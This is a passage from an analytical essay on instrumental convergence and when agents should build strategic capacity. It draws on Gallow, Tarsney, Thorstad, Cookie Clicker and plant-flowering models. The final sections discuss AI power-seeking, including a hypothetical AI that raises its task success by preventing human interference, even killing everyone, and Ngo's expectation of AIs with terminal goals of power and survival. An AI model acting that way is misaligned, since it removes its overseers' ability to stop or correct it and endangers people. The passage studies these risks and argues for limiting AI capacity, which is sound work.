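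tailcalled replied that different games of Go do share subtasks. Every game starts from the same empty grid, and patterns such as *ladders*, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, turn up again and again. None of this helps with factoring, and programmers do in fact use quite different algorithms for the two tasks. What the tasks share is a need for computing power, and people use computers for both. An agent could also do better than the general method by working out which task it faced and then running a specialised program.

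The reply works for this example, but the two explanations may be compatible, because simple hypotheses tend to succeed in a world where the same patterns keep recurring. For a bounded agent, a skill is worth the effort of learning only if the agent will need it for its own later tasks, so someone who expects to spend her life factoring numbers has no reason to study ladders.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

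Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue convergent goals, because reaching those goals would help them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), objects that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its technology first. Having more options can even be a burden, because they take longer to consider, which matters most to agents with little computation.

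A means should also be better than the available alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of someone who could get to San Francisco with a $20,000 plane ticket but could also buy one for $400. And convergence concerns what would serve most goals, which may not serve a particular agent's. Someone who treasures a particular oak tree has no reason to cut it down just because the wood would be useful for most other goals.

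Gallow then tests convergence directly by imagining an intelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. Gallow assigns each complete way the world could turn out, including what Sia herself does, a random number for how much she wants it, and proves that in any single decision she is equally likely to prefer either of two options. For example, she is no more likely to take a break from calculating digits of π to gather resources than to keep calculating, since she may simply prefer not to interrupt her calculation.

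Sia shows some biases when she has more than two options or more than one decision to make, such as tending to leave less to chance. Suppose two of her options have certain results and a third is a coin toss between two other results. If her desire for each result is an independent draw from the same bell curve, she will like the coin toss best about 30% of the time and each certain option about 35%. This is because the coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single number.

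She also tends to keep her desires. If she keeps them, she can choose prize a or prize b. If she changes them, her new desires will lead her to choose a. The three possible results are therefore keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If each is equally likely to be the one she now wants most, she keeps her desires two times out of three. For the same reason, she tends to favour having choices later. If she sees one of five prizes each day and the game ends when she takes one, there is a four in five chance that she most wants a later prize and so waits.

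However, a bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if she picks a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, she will probably play. The biases can also conflict. Gallow told a reader that plans for gaining power offer more later choices but have less predictable results, and that it was hard to tell which effect would be stronger.

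### Power without knowing the goal

Gallow's random desires cover every detail of what happens, including the agent's own acts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that the agent cares only about final outcomes, and reaches a more favourable result. In this framework, each position lets an agent bring about some set of *lotteries*, where a lottery gives a probability to every outcome. The agent has more power in a position that lets it bring about a wider range of lotteries.

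Suppose a cook can choose between two kitchens that are identical except that one has an oven. If she wants bread, she picks the one with the oven. If she wants a salad, either will do and she picks at random. If a third of her possible goals need an oven, she chooses the kitchen with the oven with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Tarsney proves that when one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is always more likely to choose the stronger position. If the extra resources would let it improve on every lottery in the weaker position, as a supply of money or energy might, it is practically certain to choose the stronger one.

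Free information is an example of the first kind of advantage, because an agent can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. But reading and remembering take effort for a bounded agent, so information is seldom free.

In most real choices, each position offers something the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Two restaurants, each with ten dishes served partly at random, illustrate why. In the first, a diner can rule out one dish and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, she can name a favourite, which she gets with probability 1/4, and she gets each of the others with probability 1/12.

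| Diner | Chance of a good meal at the first | Chance of a good meal at the second |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every dish but one | 1 | 11/12 |
| Likes only one dish | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Easily pleased diners want the power to prevent the worst outcome, while fussy diners want the power to promote the best one. We therefore need to know which type of diner is more common to say which restaurant gives its customers more power.

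Power is a more reliable guide for planning when an agent could gain nearly all of it. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be in the best possible position whatever it wanted, and coming close to that would be nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world where many others are strong and seeking power is risky.

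In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes counting options. Turner and colleagues' theorem that extra options usually bring more POWER suggests that most agents would avoid a shutdown state, because they can't reach any other state from it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most agents would rather go there than anywhere else.

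If defenders of the theorem accept this, they must also accept that people could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. They could reply that no sensible agent would care which sheep-counting state it was in. That reply is surely right, but it means that the number of states was never a good guide to what real agents want. The useless switches that raised a person's empowerment support the same conclusion.

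Gallow and Tarsney differ mainly in what they assume goals are about, but both find that agents tend to favour positions that leave them more choices later. An agent can therefore expect strategic capacity to be useful for most goals when gaining it requires few resources and rules out few options. The more the agent has to give up for that capacity, the more it needs to know about its own goal.

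### When to stop preparing

The cost of building capacity is often time that the agent could have spent on its goal. Suppose an agent has ten steps and starts with a capacity of 1. At each step it can either double its capacity or produce output equal to its capacity. It should do all its investing first, so that every productive step benefits. If it invests for k steps, its total output is

(10 − k) × 2^k.

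If investing adds only one unit of capacity each time, the total is (10 − k) × (1 + k).

| Steps spent investing | Output if investing doubles capacity | Output if investing adds one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 32 | 24 |
| 4 | 96 | 30 |
| 5 | 160 | 30 |
| 8 | 512 | 18 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Over ten steps, an agent that wants output should invest for eight or nine if each investment doubles its capacity, and for four or five if each adds one unit. An agent that wants only capacity would invest for all ten steps and produce nothing. Its final capacity would be 1,024 with doubling or 11 with one-unit growth.

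The stopping rule is the same in both cases. A unit of capacity gained now will produce one unit of output in every step that remains. Investing is worthwhile as long as

capacity gained × steps remaining afterwards > output given up now.

Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Cookie Clicker*, worked out a similar rule for an online game in which players spend cookies on things that make cookies faster. If the aim is to reach M cookies as soon as possible, the best strategy always consists of a buying phase followed by a waiting phase. Suppose the player makes G cookies a second and can pay y cookies to make x more per second. Buying is worthwhile if it shortens the total wait:

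y/G + M/(G + x) ≤ M/G,

which simplifies to M/y ≥ 1 + G/x.

If the target is 1,000 cookies and each item costs 100 cookies and adds one cookie a second, the player should buy items until the rate reaches 9 a second. A player who starts at one cookie a second then reaches the target in about 383 seconds, compared with 1,000 seconds if they buy nothing and about 405 if they keep buying until the rate reaches 20. Moderate overinvestment does little harm here because it only delays reaching the target. With a fixed deadline, as in the ten-step example, an agent that overinvests can lose everything.

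If the player aims to reach a certain rate of production, the waiting phase disappears, and with one kind of item the best strategy is to buy whenever possible. But Demaine and colleagues prove that when there are several kinds of item and their prices rise, finding the order of purchases that reaches a given rate fastest is NP-hard. They also found a simple rule for reaching a large number of cookies in close to the best possible time.

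Plants have to divide their time in the same way. In a model of annual plants that Johansson and Bolmgren (2019), in *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?*, analyse, new growth can go into leaves and stems, which speed up later growth, or into flowers and seeds. The plant should switch to reproduction at the moment when one more unit of leaf and stem would produce exactly one unit of reproductive mass by the end of the season. If it grows by a constant fraction f of its size each day in a season of T days, this happens on day

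T − 1/f.

A plant that grows by 5% a day in a season of 150 days should therefore switch on day 130.

A more complicated model for perennials gives the same formula. In *Testing a General Theory for Optimal Flowering Time in Deciduous Perennial Plants*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which growth rates vary with the length of the season. They used two experiments in which researchers had grown plants from different parts of Sweden in the same garden, with 15 populations of purple loosestrife and eight of goldenrod. Flowering times followed the predicted curve. But Park and colleagues fitted the differences in growth rate to the flowering data instead of measuring them separately, so the experiments support the general shape of the curve better than the exact rule.

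A plant can't calculate when to flower, so it relies on cues. Biologists often predict flowering by adding up the warmth since spring. Johansson and Bolmgren show that a plant using this cue would flower at the best time as long as the season's total warmth is the same every year. In an unusually long season it would flower too early, because the cue measures the growing time already past, while the best date depends on how much is left. A person who decides to stop studying after a fixed number of courses makes the same kind of mistake if her career is longer than she expected.

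### Preparing without a deadline

The stopping rule depends on the number of steps remaining, which many agents don't know. Suppose an agent can double its capacity at each step, and after every step there is a 10% chance that its work ends for good. If it starts producing now with a capacity of 1, it can expect to produce 10 units in total. If it first doubles its capacity once, it can expect 0.9 × 2 × 10 = 18, and if it does so twice, 32.4. Each postponement raises the expected total, but an agent that always postpones never produces anything. This is a form of the *procrastination paradox*.

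The paradox depends on growth that never slows. If each investment adds one unit instead, postponing once more is worthwhile only while the agent's capacity is below 9, so the agent again has a point at which to stop. Most real investments eventually bring smaller returns, which is probably why agents seldom face the paradox in its pure form.

Kumar and Kokotajlo propose that an agent should take an obvious action that leads directly towards its goal whenever it sees one. This rule works for a goal that the agent either reaches or doesn't. For example, a traveller who can see the town should walk to it instead of collecting more maps. But the rule fails in the ten-step example, where the agent can produce output from the start. If it did so at every step, it would end up with 10 units instead of a possible 512.

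A reply in the discussion of *P₂B* suggests nearly the opposite, that for almost any goal an agent should mostly work on improving its planning and only occasionally spend a little effort on how to achieve the goal. This is about right when capacity doubles at every step, since the agent should then invest for at least eight steps out of ten. It is too much preparation when capacity grows by one unit, and an agent that already knows what to do may need hardly any.

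### Default, standing goal or terminal goal

An agent that builds capacity only when it sees no direct step toward its goal avoids a lot of deliberation. One commenter on *P₂B* described doing this in research by reading textbooks when unsure what to try next, so as to be better prepared for the problem later. This habit can postpone a project indefinitely, because there is always another textbook to read and the next step in original work is seldom obvious. Someone who follows it needs to set a limit in advance, such as a month of reading, and then try something even if she still feels unready. The habit also leads an agent to take an available direct step even when building capacity would help more.

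Alternatively, the agent can give capacity a standing value and weigh it against everything else. Suppose the agent treats each unit of capacity as worth 5 units of output in the version of the ten-step example where capacity grows slowly. It invests until its capacity reaches 5, then produces for the remaining six steps and gets 30, the best possible result. If it valued each unit at 3, it would still get 24. But if it valued each unit at 20, it would invest for all ten steps and produce nothing.

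Assigning capacity a fixed value fails completely when investing doubles capacity, because the agent then gains as many units of capacity by investing as it would gain units of output by producing. If it values a unit of capacity at more than one unit of output, it will always invest, and if it values it at less, it never will. To do well, it has to lower the value as the deadline approaches, setting it to the number of steps that remain after the present one. People do something like this when they save during their working lives and spend their savings after they retire.

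An agent that wants capacity as a terminal goal doesn't lower its value in this way. It has no reason to stop investing, and may even refuse to use its capacity if doing so would reduce it. An agent that can work out consequences doesn't need such a goal to acquire capacity. Arbital compares this to plane tickets, which every passenger buys to get somewhere, without wanting tickets for their own sake.

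The case is different for an agent that can't trace the consequences well enough. Arbital's example is human curiosity. Our distant ancestors couldn't estimate how useful a piece of knowledge would be, and natural selection gave us a desire to know things whether or not we can see a use for them. Kumar and Kokotajlo similarly think that agents which rely on shortcuts often come to pursue money or other means as final goals. They cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who expects some trained AI systems to develop terminal goals such as power, survival and learning, because these things are useful in many environments.

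Wanting capacity for its own sake can therefore be a reasonable substitute for calculation, provided that something else stops the agent from investing in it indefinitely. Curiosity works fairly well in people because they also get hungry and have other things to do. An agent that wants capacity has the same protection if it also has other goals, but without them nothing will make it stop.

Most bounded agents would probably do best to treat strategic capacity as a standing intermediate goal whose value falls as time runs out. When they can't estimate that value, they can default to building capacity for a limited time.

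### What capacity costs other agents

Building strategic capacity takes an agent's time, and it may also harm other agents. tailcalled argues that people want AI systems to seek some forms of power. For example, a system that can earn money by itself is more useful than one that can't. On this view, the difficulty is directing the power towards what people want.

Erik Jenner, who also studied look-ahead in Leela's chess network, replied in a comment that accepting some power-seeking doesn't mean accepting an unlimited amount. His example is an AI system asked to build working nanotechnology. The system needs materials, computing power and experiments, but it might raise its chance of success further by preventing any human interference, in the extreme case by killing everyone. If its chance was 95% with a laboratory and 99% with all interference ruled out, a system that cared only about the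 task would choose the 99%. The people who gave it the task would much prefer the 95% chance, because they want to be able to stop it.

tailcalled partly agreed but thought "limiting power-seeking" too vague an aim, since power is often what the users want. Designers first need to work out which kinds they want to limit. A system could be safe to correct even if it built up a large infrastructure, as long as it chose never to use that infrastructure against the people entitled to correct it.

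One person can have strategic capacity without taking it away from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping that one of them suggested. Each of them therefore has complete power over the order. But if they wanted different toppings and stopped giving way, one person could be sure of getting her choice only if the others couldn't prevent it.

How far an agent will go to gain power also depends on what else it values. Thorstad separates three claims that writers on convergence often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will seek it, and that they will seek so much that they permanently disempower humanity. People find money useful and work for it, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue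 that a state may seek power without destroying all its rivals, partly because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

These comparisons show that seeking power needn't lead to catastrophe, but they rely on agents that care about others. Thorstad argues that AI systems understand moral reasons well enough to avoid the crudest mistakes. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused to give people tumours for research when asked to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer seeking a cure for cancer. This is weak evidence, because what a system says it would do may differ from what it does when it has the opportunity.

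Other agents also can't easily check what an agent's capacity is for. An agent that gathers resources to help its neighbours may look the same as one that gathers them to use against its neighbours, until it starts using them. This is a reason to limit how much capacity an agent acquires, rather than rely only on its promises about how it will use that capacity. In Jenner's example, the people in charge could give the system a laboratory and a fixed budget, and accept that it will sometimes fail where a more powerful system would have succeeded.
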